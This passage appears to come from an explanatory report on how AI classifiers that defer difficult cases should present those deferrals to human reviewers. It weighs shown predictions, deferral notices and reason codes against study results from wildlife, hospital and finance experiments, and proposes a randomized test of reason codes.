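| Prediction and explanation | None of these studies | Unknown |
| Prediction without explanation | Bondi and colleagues, Jabbour and colleagues, Papenmeier and colleagues | Wrong predictions did more harm than right ones did good, or lowered accuracy by 12 points where nearly all were wrong |
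| Reason code only | None of these studies | Unknown |
| Notice of deferral only | Bondi and colleagues, Jabbour and colleagues | 3.5 points more accurate on photographs; 11 more missed treatments per 100 patients who needed one |
| Nothing | Bondi and colleagues; Jabbour and colleagues tested cases without any AI | The baseline for the other results |

The case against showing the prediction first is fairly strong, because all three studies found that people followed wrong predictions on difficult cases. An attribution might help a reviewer spot the error, but explanations tend to be least reliable on the cases that a classifier defers. Jabbour and colleagues note that earlier research on explanations found mixed results and that some explanations led people to trust a faulty model.

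Seeing the AI's answer may also discourage reviewers from admitting that they cannot decide. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that just having access to an AI tool nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgment, and that paying them for accuracy did not restore it. This matters when the best decision on a deferred case is to order another test.

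A compromise is to hide the prediction until the reviewer has recorded an answer, then show the prediction and let the reviewer change the answer. The record would then hold both the independent and final answers, so an auditor could count how often reviewers corrected a mistake after seeing the prediction and how often they introduced one. None of these experiments tested this order.

Reviewers can tell that a model has deferred even if no message says so. If a queue contains only deferred cases, they will know why each case is there. In the hospital experiment, a blank in place of one score would also have signalled a deferral. The hospital could hide all three scores whenever the model defers on one, but that would withhold good predictions too. The patients with an unreliable prediction had 28 such predictions in total, along with 41 others that were mostly correct. Compared with having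 no AI, clinicians were about 7 percentage points more accurate when they saw correct predictions and about 7 points less accurate when they saw a deferral message. Hiding all the scores for these patients would therefore gain about two correct decisions and lose about three. Clinicians would probably miss fewer treatments, so the hospital might accept the loss.

A plain notice of deferral is a reasonable default when each case involves a single question. When a case involves several, the notice should make clear that the deferred question is still open, and the hospital should count missed treatments separately from unnecessary ones. These recommendations go a little beyond the evidence, since nobody has tested them in a working clinic.

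The notice can also change how people treat the machine's advice on other cases. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave people a series of personal finance decisions with advice from an AI system. One group got advice on every decision. The other group learned that the system advised selectively, and got no advice on some decisions, which were chosen at random. People who considered themselves expert in finance accepted more of the advice they received when the system was selective, while acceptance tended to fall among the rest.

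The researchers attribute the experts' response to relief from having to repeatedly weigh advice against their own judgment. The advice was always sound, so accepting it was the right choice. With a less reliable system, greater acceptance could mean more automation bias. The main outcome was acceptance of advice, so it does not show how well people decided when the system gave none.

### Would a reason help?

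Neither the wildlife experiment nor the hospital experiment gave participants a specific reason for each deferral, so neither can show whether a reason code helps. Papenmeier and colleagues told the group without suggestions that the software had not reached a final decision on some phrases, but this message was the same for every phrase. They list reasons for abstaining as a subject for future research.

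Some codes probably help reviewers more than others. "The last 43 tokens of the letter are missing" gives the reviewer something to do and does not favour either answer. "Low confidence" adds little to the notice itself. "Between pneumonia and heart failure" directs the clinician to a useful comparison, but it reveals part of the prediction and could lead them to neglect COPD. A code can also be false. If a borderline case gets the code for novelty, a reviewer who believes it may look for something unusual and overlook the ordinary comparison that would settle the case.

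A hospital or bank could test this by randomly giving reviewers the same deferred cases with a plain notice, the actual reason code, or a vague sentence of similar length. If the code helped more than the vague sentence, its content would be responsible, since both make the reviewer stop and read. The test should use the deployed rejector, so that the codes are wrong as often as they would be in practice, and report results for each code separately. Each group would need about 3,100 decisions for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain like the wildlife notice's (58.4% to 61.9%), and more if each reviewer made many decisions.
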